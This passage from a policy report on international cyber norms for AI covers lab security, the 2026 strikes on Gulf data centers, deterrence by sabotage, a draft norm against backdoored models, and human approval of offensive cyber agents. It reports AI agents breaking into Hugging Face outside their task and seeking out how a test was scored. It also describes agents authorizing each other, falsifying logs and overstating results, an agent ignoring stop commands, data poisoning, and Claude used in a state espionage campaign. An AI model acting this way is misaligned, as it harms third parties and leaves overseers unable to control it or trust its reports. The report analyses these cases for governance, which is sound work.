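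Laboratories publish little that would show where they fall on this scale. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it tightened security under its own policy, which aimed to stop most attackers, including criminal groups, but not states that target the company specifically. That is closer to RAND's third level than to its fourth. In 2026, Rosen and Covino judged the industry more harshly, concluding that the security of most frontier companies leaves them open to highly capable states and criminals alike. If they are right about the criminals, most companies have not reached even the third level.

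The most alarming claims come from an April 2025 report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, which Arnold (2025) summarizes in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*. Gladstone described attacks costing less than $20,000 that could paralyze a data center. It also judged that Chinese intelligence probably already had access to important intellectual property, including model weights. Arnold attributes the findings to extraordinary inside access, but the claim about Chinese intelligence is a judgment of likelihood rather than a documented theft, and Gladstone, which advises on security, has some interest in finding it poor. Arnold, a political scientist, would treat the riskiest models and the methods for building them as state secrets, in data centers that the government audits. Like the other American proposals, this one does not depend on foreign governments keeping a promise.

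### The data centers in the Iran war

The best-documented attacks on data centers so far were drone strikes. On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones struck Amazon's cloud facilities in the Gulf. Amazon said that two data centers in the United Arab Emirates were "directly struck" and that a drone landing nearby damaged a third in Bahrain, according to Fox 11 Los Angeles' *Iranian drone strikes on Amazon data centers expose cloud industry’s vulnerability*. UNIDIR calls this the first documented deliberate attack on commercial data centers in a military operation.

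Abuwasel's *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes* (2026) reports that two of Amazon's three zones in the Emirates went down together, although Amazon divides each region into about three separate zones so that customers can carry on if one fails. It also reports that several banks, two payment companies and the ride-hailing service Careem had outages, and that some companies with little business in the Middle East only then learned that their data ran through the region. The sites in the Emirates and Bahrain were still offline in mid-September, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026). In July, Iran's Revolutionary Guards also claimed to have destroyed the Bahrain site with cruise missiles, but Bahrain had not confirmed this when Daily Pakistan published *Amazon Web Services' Cloud Infrastructure in Bahrain comes under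 Iranian Strikes* (2026).

The cyber norms do not apply to drone strikes, because norm (f) concerns ICT activity. The law of armed conflict governs physical attacks in war. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* explains that an attacker may strike a data center only if it makes an effective contribution to the enemy's military action and damaging it offers a definite military advantage. Amazon's contracts with the Pentagon are not enough to meet this test, because the particular building has to serve the military. If in doubt, the attacker must treat it as civilian. The Revolutionary Guards said that the centers supported American military and intelligence networks, but there is no public evidence that the three that were hit did so, or that the strikes hampered American operations. The strikes did cause well-documented outages for civilians.

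A ban on hacking data centers would face the same problem of mixed use. Fortune (2026) reports that Pentagon networks run on the same commercial infrastructure as banks and ride-hailing apps. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* notes that Ukraine's Delta command system runs on a public cloud and that the American targeting system Maven runs on Amazon's. Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) attributes this to modern sensors, which produce more data than armies can process on their own servers. As a result, one data center may hold both a country's hospital systems and its military targeting software.

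Lawyers disagree about how an attacker must treat civilian servers, such as a hospital's, in a data center that also supports military action. A lawyer quoted by The Intercept (2026) says that under the dominant view, the whole facility can become a military objective once part of it contributes effectively to military action. According to Just Security, the United States and Israel do not count the civilian servers separately when they weigh harm to civilians, at least where an attacker cannot hit one part of a building without the rest. The International Committee of the Red Cross, it reports, holds that the attacker must count them and must choose a more precise method if one is feasible.

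A cyber operation may be that more precise method. Hackers might be able to cut off an army's access to its files without touching the hospital's, whereas a missile would start a fire that destroys both. A norm that closed data centers to hackers but left them open to missiles would therefore push a careful attacker toward the more destructive weapon. To avoid this, the norm would have to apply only in peacetime or allow lawful attacks in war. A blanket exception for any data center that serves an army would be too broad, because most large commercial clouds serve one.

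States could also keep military work out of data centers that serve the public. SMEX wants governments and cloud companies to take precautions so that data centers do not become lawful targets. UNIDIR leaves open whether the law already requires armies to physically separate their systems from civilian ones. It also points out that a cloud can spread an army's data across neutral countries, which gives an enemy a reason to attack there and widen the war. ICT4Peace (2026) adds that current plans for governing AI assume its infrastructure will stay civilian, identifiable and stable. Separation would make that assumption true again, but armies moved to commercial clouds because their own servers could not keep up, and few would go back for a voluntary norm.

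### Why some strategists want sabotage to stay possible

The main argument against protecting AI laboratories is that rivals may one day need to attack them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a system of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, modeled on the nuclear standoff. The paper is about superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

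The argument, as summarized in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49*, is that a state that builds superintelligence will either keep control of it, and be able to undermine its rivals' security, or lose control of it and endanger every state, including itself. Because both outcomes endanger rivals, they will threaten to sabotage the project before it is finished, for instance by cyberattack, and the threat alone may persuade the builder to hold back. States refrain from a bid for AI dominance because they expect rivals to sabotage it, much as they refrain from a nuclear first strike because they fear retaliation.

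*Superintelligence Strategy* lists means that range from espionage and sabotage through hacking and open cyberattacks to attacks on nearby power plants, physical strikes on data centers and threats against targets unrelated to AI. A norm against stealing from, disrupting or corrupting laboratories would rule out the mildest of these. Espionage also matters to the scheme because a state has to know what its rival is building before it can decide whether to object. Without hacking, it could then only protest or bomb. The paper calls a moratorium on AI development "aspirational", and anyone who believes governments will never agree to one could reasonably see cyber sabotage as the least violent way to slow development.

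Critics doubt that these threats would work as a brake. *The Jackpot Jinx or Why Superintelligence Strategy Is Wrong*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the threats never settle into a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing only its own conduct, and would more likely lead to miscalculation and open conflict. The differences from the nuclear case support this. Nuclear retaliation follows an unmistakable event, a launch, and both sides know roughly how terrible it would be. Nothing comparable marks the start of a bid for superintelligence, which from outside looks much like any other large training run. A rival could strike too early, hitting an ordinary commercial model, or too late. The builder can also weaken the threat by hiding the project, keeping copies in several places, or hurrying to finish before anyone acts.

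Another LessWrong essay, *Superintelligence Strategy A Pragmatic Path to Doom*, objects that a regime of blackmail, cyberattacks and strikes on power plants sounds like a hot war. The Center for AI Safety answers that threats alone might be enough, as they have been with nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply to critics that no superpower would let a rival turn a lead in AI into a lasting geopolitical advantage, so states will make such threats whatever anyone recommends, and the task is to make those threats stable. This is their strongest point, but it is a prediction about what governments will do, and the Gulf strikes don't confirm it. Iran attacked Amazon's data centers over their alleged role in a war that had already begun, not to stop anyone from building a superintelligence.

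The deterrence argument is a serious objection to a ban on disrupting frontier training projects, but it has much less force against a ban on corrupting models that ordinary people use. A voluntary ban on disrupting training would not remove any state's ability to attack, and a government that thought its survival was at stake would break it. The deterrent might therefore survive quite well, but the norm would fail in the case that matters most. By contrast, a flaw hidden in a public model does not stop a rival's secret project, and it may harm hospitals and companies anywhere, including in the saboteur's own country.

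### The financial-data precedent

In 2017 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, proposed a norm for finance, another industry on which rival states depend. States would promise not to manipulate the integrity of financial institutions' data and algorithms, and to respond promptly to requests for help in stopping such manipulation. The norm left states free to read financial records, which avoided a dispute with intelligence services that had long tracked financial flows and would continue to do so.

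Carnegie addressed the proposal to the G20, which did not adopt it as a norm, but the logic was sound. A government that falsified records at a large foreign bank could not confine the damage to an enemy, because it might start a panic about every other bank, including those that held its own reserves and paid for its exports. It could also get most of what it stood to gain more safely by other means. Isolated states had a smaller stake in the system. American prosecutors blame North Korea for using fraudulent payment orders to steal $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank in 2016.

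Rivals in AI have far fewer shared interests. If an American laboratory loses a month of training, its Chinese competitors gain a month on it, and the reverse is also true. Theft favors the attacker even more, because the thief gains a working model and the victim's lead shrinks. A closed training cluster has no foreign customers who would suffer from its failure. Commercial data centers are more like banks, as the outages in the Gulf showed, and a state whose own companies rent space in foreign clouds has a reason to leave them alone. But that reason is commercial and tends to disappear when a war starts.

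Shared models and data most resemble the financial system. Developers in many countries download the same open-weight models and train on the same public collections of text and code. Americans for Responsible Innovation notes that NIST, the American standards agency, is concerned about "algorithmic monoculture", in which many important decisions rely on the same model and therefore fail together. A government that poisoned a popular dataset couldn't control which countries' developers used it, and its own citizens could end up buying a product with the flaw.

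States have a weaker shared interest in protecting AI models from sabotage than in protecting bank records, because a state that plants a hidden flaw in a model knows what it is and can warn its own agencies or filter the data they use. No government can protect itself as well from a banking panic. States still have some shared interest in keeping models free of such flaws, since warning a few agencies would leave the rest of the country exposed, and anyone who finds a flaw can use it. But even the stronger shared interest in accurate bank records did not produce a norm.

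### A draft norm and two test cases

The arguments so far favor a narrow norm that does not cover espionage or war and uses wording states have already accepted in norm (i). It could read: "States should not introduce harmful hidden functions into AI models that the public can use, or into the data and software used to build them, and should not knowingly support others in doing so."

In the poisoned-data case, a government's hackers add doctored samples to a public collection of computer code on which laboratories in several countries train their models. The models learn to write login software with a particular flaw that the hackers know how to exploit. The draft covers this from the moment the hackers plant the samples, before any damage occurs. It applies whether or not anyone has named the laboratories as critical, and the victim need not first show that the operation broke international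 law, although the experts' general remark about lawful action would still apply. The draft also contains the promise that norm (i) lacks, though breaches would be hard to detect.

The draft also covers a government that orders its own company to hide a function in a model it exports. Most countries depend on foreign models, mainly American and Chinese ones, so this half of the rule would give them a reason to support it. Washington and Beijing would each be making a promise to the other's customers. They might accept that because the promise would help their laboratories sell abroad.

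The draft would not apply if the hackers merely filled the collection with bad code to make the resulting models perform worse, because there would be no hidden function. It would also miss a state that published masses of propaganda online in the hope that models would learn from it. This second gap is probably worth keeping, because governments already disagree bitterly about what counts as false information and would not agree on what "harmful" means in a norm that covered chatbots' political opinions. The draft also excludes models that armies build for themselves, which supporters of sabotage as a deterrent would welcome. They might still object that it protects the training data of any laboratory that sells to the public, even one pursuing a superintelligence project. They could still use open disruption, which the draft does not mention.

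The draft does not apply if a foreign intelligence service copies the weights of an unreleased model and runs them on its own computers, since the spies have changed nothing in the model. Adding "or copy the weights of another state's AI models" would cover this case, and the act is clear enough to put in a norm. But a thief might never be caught, and the collapse of the 2015 pledge on trade secrets gives little reason to expect strong states to comply. The memo from IAPS shows that the American advisers who worry most about stolen weights also want more spying on Chinese laboratories. Including theft would probably lose the draft the support of the states whose conduct matters most, and with it the protection against poisoned models. Bringing laboratories up to RAND's fourth and fifth security levels is a more promising way to protect weights. It will be slow and expensive, but it does not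 depend on a rival keeping its word.

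## Should a human have to approve what an offensive cyber agent does?

A person should have to give approval before an agent deletes data, shuts down a system or interrupts a service in another country. States could plausibly accept this rule, because a commander would only have to give one more order at the end of an operation. Requiring approval for every break-in would protect more people, but governments would probably ignore that rule or treat approval as a formality. Requiring only a way to stop the agent would be too weak, because operators may notice a problem too late. In the best-documented case of agents leaving their assigned task, the company running them noticed only after the attack had ended.

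### Four points at which a person can decide

Governments can all promise "human control" and mean different things by it, so a norm has to specify which decision a person must make. Under target approval, a person chooses the organization or network to attack, and the agent decides the rest. Under intrusion approval, a person also agrees to each break-in. Under effects approval, the agent may break in and explore the network on its own, but it must wait for a person's approval before it damages or disables anything. The weakest version requires only a way to halt the agent while it is running.

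Suppose a military cyber unit uses an AI agent to disable the cargo system of a foreign port that handles weapons shipments. The agent studies the port's network from outside and finds that it is well defended but that a small IT contractor has remote access to it. The agent breaks into the contractor's network, steals a password, enters the port's network, and erases the cargo database and its backups. The contractor also looks after a hospital's computers, which the agent could reach by the same route.

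| Rule | What the officer in charge must do | What the agent may do without asking |
|---|---|---|
| Target approval | Name the port before launch | Choose the route, break in and erase the database |
| Intrusion approval | Name the port, then approve the break-ins at the contractor and the port | Explore each network once inside, and erase the database |
| Effects approval | Name the port, then approve the erasure | Break into the contractor, the port and possibly the hospital |
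| Stop function | Launch the agent and be able to halt it | Everything, until someone halts it |

Only intrusion approval requires anyone to think about the hospital before the agent enters its network. Effects approval lets the agent in, but the hospital's computers should keep working. The result of target approval depends on how the unit reads its order, since an officer could interpret "the port" broadly enough to include any network that leads to it. A stop function is useful during the days or weeks the agent spends looking for a way in, but the erasure may take seconds, leaving almost no time to use it.

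The timing of human decisions also matters in law. *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (Saito, Godsoe and Phan, 2026) compares three civilian hackers in a war. One uses a language model to draft an attack script and launches it himself, another approves each step that an agent proposes, and the third sets up a team of agents, gives them a goal and leaves. Civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in the fighting, and the first two hackers clearly do. The third doesn't meet the usual test, which is whether a person's act causes the harm in one step, because the agents make the important choices after he has gone. The law then treats him much like a weapons factory worker, who keeps that protection.

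A state cannot use the same gap to escape responsibility for its own military. Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026) point out in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* that the conduct of a state's organs counts as the state's conduct, whether a person or a machine carried out the act. If the port's owner can show which military unit launched the agent, the unit's government has to answer for it. That helps after the damage is done, whereas a rule on human approval is meant to prevent some of the damage and make it harder for a government to say it never intended the rest.

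### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) is the clearest public account of an operation in which humans made few of the decisions. In mid-September 2025 the company detected hackers using its coding tool, Claude Code, against roughly 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The hackers broke into a handful of them. Anthropic named the group GTG-1002 and judged with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored it.

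A person began each campaign by entering a target. Claude then mapped the target's systems, often for several organizations at once, looked for flaws, wrote attack code and tested it. It produced a report, and a person decided whether to go ahead with the break-in. In one example from Anthropic, Claude worked on this part for one to four hours and the person for two to ten minutes. After the break-in, Claude collected passwords and tried them on other systems, and people authorized their use to move deeper into the network. Claude then copied and sorted data for two to six hours, and a person took five to twenty minutes to approve what to steal.

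Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, and in announcing the report it said that humans made "perhaps 4-6" important decisions per campaign. The company calls this the first documented large-scale cyberattack that AI carried out largely without human intervention, but people did intervene, at roughly the points where a norm would require them to. GTG-1002 would have satisfied a rule on target approval and much of one on intrusion approval. Anthropic did not report any damage, so a rule on effects approval would not have applied.

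No norm made the hackers keep these approvals. They may have wanted to limit the risk of exposure, as any intelligence service would. They also needed someone to check Claude's work, because it often overstated its results, reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as secret discoveries. If this was the main reason for the approvals, human approval will become rarer as models make fewer mistakes, and a norm requiring it would matter more in a few years than it does today.

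Outside researchers doubted much of the account. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) reports that Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, couldn't believe that attackers got a model to do what they wanted 90 percent of the time when everyone else struggled. Kevin Beaumont, an independent researcher, said the hackers had invented nothing new, and the article reports no sign that AI made the attacks stealthier or more powerful than ordinary ones. A commentary in SC Media put the success rate at 10 to 17 percent and questioned how Anthropic had identified the group. In The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, the AI scientist Yann LeCun, a prominent advocate of open models, accused the company of using "dubious studies" to get open models regulated out of existence.

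The critics are right that outsiders cannot check the claim that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work. Anthropic inferred the figure from the pace and volume of requests, and it corrected a claim about that pace the day after its announcement. But for a norm, the share of work matters less than who made which decision. If Claude had done only half the work, the hackers would still have approved break-ins after a few minutes' reading. The low success rate is a good reason not to panic about AI attacks, but a weaker reason to reject a rule on who approves them.

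Other governments are also moving toward using AI in offensive cyber operations. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* cites reports from June 2026 that Anthropic was helping the US National Security Agency use its Mythos model for offensive operations. It also describes an AI-assisted attack that Taiwan announced last summer, and says that Taiwan's authorities suspected hackers linked to China.

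### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets, without being told to. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several models at the time, with weaker safeguards than it uses in its products. The incident is evidence of how far agents can depart from a task, but not of how states behave, because no government was involved.

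Two organizations that study AI risk, METR and Redwood Research, sent three researchers to OpenAI to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched had communicated with each other, although they should have worked in isolation. About 700 of those joined the attack on the company Hugging Face. The agents that started communicating usually had impossible test tasks, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the test was scored so that they could get a better score.

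Many agents recognized that this was outside their task. One described the attack in its reasoning as "arguably unauthorized" and then returned to its goal. This is a serious problem for target approval, because an agent may not keep to a list of permitted targets in its instructions. The limits have to be in the network or the software around the agent, where it cannot override them.

Some agents have waited for permission from other agents rather than from a person. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes one that paused because its instructions covered the test target and not Hugging Face. Another agent then wrote "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. A military system made of many agents could fail in the same way if one agent can send a message that the others accept as an order. Approval therefore has to come from a person, through a channel that the agents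 cannot write to.

The attack ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI's alarm went off on 19 July, over something else the agents were doing inside the company, and OpenAI linked the two a day later. One of its teams had seen agents communicating without permission in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident in early July didn't know how significant this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several such signs. OpenAI could presumably have halted the agents at any time, but a stop function is of little use to operators who don't know that something needs stopping.

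Even a stop command can fail if it relies on the agent to obey. Saito and colleagues describe a much smaller case from February 2026, where a user asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act on its own. The agent lost that instruction, began deleting emails, and ignored repeated commands to stop until the user shut down the program.

METR also found that about 7 percent of the agents whose records it examined had falsified some entries. The cases it spotted were in obvious small tests, and the agents were trying to fool the automatic scoring, not the people running the tests. Still, a government that relied on an agent's own log to learn what happened in a foreign network could be misled.

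These findings have limits. The researchers spent six days on site, and OpenAI set the scope of their investigation and could redact unpublished information. The researchers read most of the records with AI tools that they call often unreliable. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 in computing credits. The test was also unusually likely to produce this behavior, since 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other came from a group of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. A military agent with a feasible mission and better containment might stray much less, but its instructions would already permit it to attack somebody, which would remove one restraint on its behavior.

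### What the military-AI declarations offer

The idea that a person should decide comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, which states have held since 2014 under the UN convention on inhumane conventional weapons. The best-known phrase from that debate is "meaningful human control". In the standard philosophical account, which Nayak and colleagues summarize, a system is under such control if it responds to the relevant human reasons and its results can be traced to a person who understood what it could do. Some authors want a deliberate human judgment about each attack. Others observe that armies spread decisions over many people and stages, so no single person at a trigger controls the outcome. That description fits cyber operations better, since the person who picks the port may never meet the one who launches the agent.

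Governments have mostly kept cyber operations out of this debate. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons, the best-known national policy of its kind, has excluded cyberspace capabilities since 2012.

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, covers military uses of AI in general. Like the cyber norms, it is voluntary. More than fifty states have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. It asks states to have senior officials oversee uses with serious consequences, to test their systems, and to be able to detect unintended behavior and switch a system off. It does not require a person to approve each attack. An early version called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the final version does not.

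The same call was repeated at the REAIM summits on military AI, which the Netherlands and South Korea started in The Hague in 2023. The second summit, in Seoul in 2024, produced a "Blueprint for Action" that asks states to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions. About sixty states supported it, but China, which had endorsed the statement from The Hague, did not. At the third summit, in Spain in February 2026, the United States also withheld its support.

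China did accept the nuclear point in a different setting, in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The one-sentence statement covered only that decision. Neither government had wanted to hand it to a machine, so neither gave up anything it wanted, and each gained some reassurance about the other. Effects approval is similarly narrow, requiring a human decision only at the last, most dangerous step. It is a harder promise to keep, however, because only a handful of people can order a nuclear strike, while dozens of military and intelligence units may be able to disable a foreign computer system.

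The humanitarian argument is more recent. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) warned the July plenary about AI and submitted a working paper, *Preventing ICT Threats to Civilian Populations in Times of Armed Conflict* (2026). According to the United Nations transcript, the ICRC's delegate asked states for practical measures to reduce harm to civilians. In the same debate, Pakistan called for "regulatory guardrails" on offensive cyber capabilities. Neither said which decisions a person should make.

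### Rules written for cyber operations

Proposals for American operations are more detailed. In the summer of 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered a program that would let private companies hack foreign criminal groups under government supervision. A group counts as criminal unless American intelligence can show it is connected to a foreign government, so a company could end up attacking people who work for the Russian or Chinese government. The memorandum does not prohibit using agents.

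Just Security's article sets out what the government should require if companies use offensive cyber agents. Officials would test each system on simulated networks, and senior officials and political leaders would certify it before use. Operators would monitor the agents in real time, keep logs that nobody can alter, and be able to restrict the agents or shut them down. The agents would have a shorter list of permitted targets than human hackers, and Congress would be told of any operation that exceeded its limits. The main risk the article describes is that a rogue agent could set off a military confrontation or interfere with other American operations.

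None of this requires a person to approve a particular attack. Certification covers the system, much as a government certifies an aircraft without approving each flight. Certification makes sense for testing and logging, which a state can do once, and it would be a good addition to the implementation checklist. But it doesn't establish whether a particular attack, such as erasing a port's database, is wise on a given day.

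Nayak and colleagues go further and propose treaty text. It would make a state that authorizes an autonomous cyber system responsible for harm the system causes within the limits of its authorization, whether or not a person took part in any decision. They also propose scoring human control from 0 to 1, based on how well the state understands the system and can predict and override it, how much time the state has to intervene, and how well others can audit the system afterwards. The required score rises with the chance that the target is civilian, from 0.875 at 85 percent to 0.98 for a wholly civilian target. Stuxnet, the program that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, scores 0.44.

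The paper describes its weights and thresholds as illustrative, and diplomats would be unlikely to agree on exact values. Its sample is also odd for a study of autonomy, since it includes Volt Typhoon, a Chinese campaign in which hackers reportedly typed many commands by hand. A larger weakness is that the treaty text covers only harm within the limits of the authorization. If an agent authorized to attack a port also attacked a hospital, the state that deployed it could argue that the text did not apply. The paper's most useful part is its measure of the time between when the operator can first see an action and when nobody can reverse it. That interval is close to zero when an agent erases data, which is the best technical argument for requiring human approval beforehand.

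Limits on self-spreading software would be easier to define. NotPetya, malware that spread by itself through company networks in 2017, caused an estimated $10 billion in damage in 65 countries, according to Nayak and colleagues. A norm could prohibit states from releasing software that copies itself beyond networks a person has named. An AI agent that finds new ways into networks as it spreads would make such an outbreak harder to contain, but NotPetya did its damage without AI, so the rule should cover all self-spreading software. Diplomats would then not have to agree on what counts as AI.

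Nuclear command systems need a different rule, because entering them is already dangerous and a human who approves only an agent's effects would step in too late. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, suggested in 2014 that the major powers stay out of each other's nuclear command networks altogether. An intruder who only wants to watch looks the same as one who is preparing to block a launch, and a government that discovers either during a crisis may conclude that an attack is coming. States may refuse to give up this kind of spying by human hackers, but they could agree not to send agents into these networks and to build agents that cannot enter them by accident. However, nuclear networks are secret and partly shared with conventional forces, so an agent's designers may not know which ones to avoid.

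### Objections, and a rule limited to destructive effects

Military planners are likely to object first that a person is too slow. Oesch, Hutchins and colleagues (2025) warn in *Agentic AI and the Cyber Arms Race* that agents may come to create new attacks in hours, minutes or even seconds, faster than defenders can adapt. This is a good reason to automate defense at home, where software can block traffic, disconnect machines and install patches without breaking any proposed norm. It counts against human approval only when the defender strikes back. Oesch and colleagues expect that some defenders may feel forced to break into the attacker's infrastructure, but they also warn that speed and secrecy make it harder to identify the attacker, so states may retaliate on suspicion. A wrong guess does the most harm in this situation, and a minute's delay is worth accepting. The delay would still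 hurt a defender whose attacker is working through servers abroad, but that defender can usually cut the connection first.

The objection that approval becomes a formality is harder to answer. In the GTG-1002 campaign, people spent minutes reviewing hours of work, and they relied on the model's reports about its own actions. An officer who gets forty requests a day will soon approve them without reading them. This is a strong objection to intrusion approval, which produces many requests, and a weaker one to effects approval, which might produce one or two per operation. The person approving should also see evidence that does not come from the agent, such as another analyst's check of which services depend on the target system. Approval will not stop a reckless commander, but it will establish who authorized the action.

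States also have no agreed threshold for a destructive effect. The Tallinn Manual, the leading academic study of how international law applies to cyber operations, records disagreement among its experts over whether an operation that stops a system from working without physically damaging it counts as an attack. A norm could avoid that question by referring to operations that delete data, disable a system or interrupt a service. The ICRC has a good case for this broader reading, having seen cyber operations cut off power, water and banking in wartime without breaking any equipment. Some acts would still be borderline. Claude created a hidden account in one victim's database before anyone had reviewed its work, which changed the system but harmed no user. An agent may also delete log entries to hide its activity. A norm that counted such changes as destructive would cover nearly every act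 of espionage, and intelligence services would reject it.

The last objection is that whoever ignores the rule gains an advantage. In an operation like the one against the port, that advantage is a few minutes after weeks of preparation. It is larger in two situations. The first is when an agent is inside an isolated network, such as the one Stuxnet reached in Iran, and cannot contact its operators for approval. The rule therefore has to let a person approve a named target and a specific effect in advance. The second is a war in which one side wants to disable thousands of systems at once and approving each one would take too long. A state that complied would lose some speed in such a war, which is also where indiscriminate harm is most likely.

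States have their own reasons to keep the final decision in human hands. An agent that strays from its instructions can expose access that took years to build, hit an ally or start a conflict that nobody in the government wanted. The hackers behind GTG-1002 reserved some decisions for themselves even though no norm required it. A norm of human approval is therefore a better starting point than the proposed ban on stealing model weights, which would require strong states to give up something they value.

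A narrow norm could read: "Before an AI system deletes data, disables a system or interrupts a service in another state, a responsible person should approve the specific target and the intended effect." It does not cover espionage, so it would not have stopped GTG-1002. It would add most to norm (f) in cases like the agent that was sent for a ministry's email and crashed the power grid, where a government can now claim that it meant no damage. Under the new wording, the government would have to explain itself whether somebody approved the blackout or it let its agent act without approval, so outsiders would not need to prove which had happened, something they could rarely do.

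Holding agents to a stricter rule than human hackers is defensible, because a person who makes a mistake in a foreign network is at least there to notice it, and a government that sends an agent in alone has chosen to do without that check. Some military lawyers will still call the rule unfair, since a human hacker who crashes a grid by mistake breaks no similar rule.

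## Should states have to disclose the software vulnerabilities that AI finds?

States should by default report a software vulnerability to whoever can fix it, and they should limit how long they keep any vulnerability secret. Written US policy already makes disclosure the default. AI makes a time limit more urgent, because a flaw that one government finds with an AI model is probably easier for others to find too. A duty to disclose every vulnerability immediately would be a worse norm, because intelligence services would ignore it and software maintainers already receive more reports than they can handle.

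### What a government decides when it holds a zero-day

Suppose a government's hackers find a zero-day in an open-source program for transferring large files. A rival's defense ministry uses the program, and so do hospitals at home. If the hackers tell nobody, they can read the ministry's files until someone else finds the flaw. If they report it, the maintainers can write a patch, but the ministry can install it as easily as the hospitals can. The government might quietly shield a few of its own networks, but it can't protect every hospital without explaining the danger.

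An equities process makes agencies with different interests decide together whether to disclose a vulnerability. The White House published the charter of the American process in November 2017. An agency that finds or buys a zero-day submits it to the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs the secretariat and alerts the others. Ten departments and agencies, including the CIA and the Pentagon but also the Commerce and Treasury Departments, then consider how many people use the software, how much harm an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the flaw, and what intelligence it could provide. If they can't agree, they vote. If they keep a flaw secret, they have to revisit the decision a year later, as The Washington Times (2017) reported.

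The best-known failure came in 2017, shortly before the charter. The NSA had kept flaws in Microsoft's software secret, someone leaked them online, and hackers used them to build WannaCry, ransomware that crippled computers in more than 150 countries and disrupted Britain's health service. Microsoft had released a patch two months before the outbreak, reportedly after a warning from the NSA, but many victims hadn't installed it. Secret stocks of flaws and exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) still leak. In February 2026 a court sentenced Peter Williams, a former general manager of the hacking-tool company Trenchant, to seven years in prison for selling exploits to a Russian broker, according to Lawfare.

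The 2017 charter says that disclosure serves the national interest in the vast majority of cases, but outsiders can't tell whether practice matches. The U.S. Code requires a yearly report to Congress, with a public appendix that gives only the number of flaws disclosed and the number known to be patched. The number that agencies review and the number that escape review stay secret. The *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, lists 39 disclosures, of which 29 were new submissions and 10 were cases reconsidered from earlier years, so reconsideration seems to change some decisions. Without the total, 39 could be nearly everything the agencies found or a small fraction of it. The appendix lists the number patched as unknown because the intelligence agencies don't collect it.

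The process also has exemptions, as Zetter Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* points out. The charter lets agencies keep flaws out of the review when a sensitive operation or an agreement with a partner requires secrecy. A broker can therefore keep a flaw out of the process by selling it on condition that the buyer tells nobody.

Under the American process, the government decides whether to tell companies about vulnerabilities its hackers have found. Chinese rules instead require companies to report vulnerabilities to the government. Since September 2021, a company that learns of a vulnerability in its own product has had to report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours, often before fixing it. The rules also restrict publication before a patch exists and forbid passing unpublished details to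 foreigners other than the product's maker. Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso, who traced the reports in 2023, found that the ministry shares them with bodies tied to the state security service, which hacks foreign targets. China has published no procedure for deciding what happens to the reports after that.

One case suggests that the ministry expects more than the text requires. In late 2021 an Alibaba engineer reported a severe flaw in Log4j, a logging tool used in millions of programs, to its maintainers. The ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud because the company had not promptly informed it of the flaw, although Log4j was not Alibaba's product.

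### What norm (j) leaves open

Norm (j) constrains neither system, because its call for responsible reporting mainly concerns researchers and companies. A government can claim to follow it while running an excellent public reporting service and keeping a hundred zero-days of its own. China can also claim to follow it, since its rules produce many reports. The 2021 expert guidance goes slightly further and suggests that states consider policies to guide their decisions on handling vulnerabilities, but it sets no default and no time limit.

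The Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace, a group of former officials, executives and academics, proposed in 2018 that states create "procedurally transparent frameworks" for deciding whether and when to disclose vulnerabilities that the public doesn't know about. The frameworks would favor disclosure by default. The UN has not adopted the proposal.

The proposal regulates how a state decides but leaves the outcome to the state. A government could publish its procedure, start every meeting from the presumption of disclosure and still find reasons to keep most of its vulnerabilities secret. The American figures show how little the public learns from a published procedure alone. The proposal would still require those who want to keep a flaw secret to make the case for it. In the file-transfer case, the state's hackers would have to persuade the officials responsible for hospitals,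 who might never hear of the flaw in a state with no equities process.

### What AI has changed

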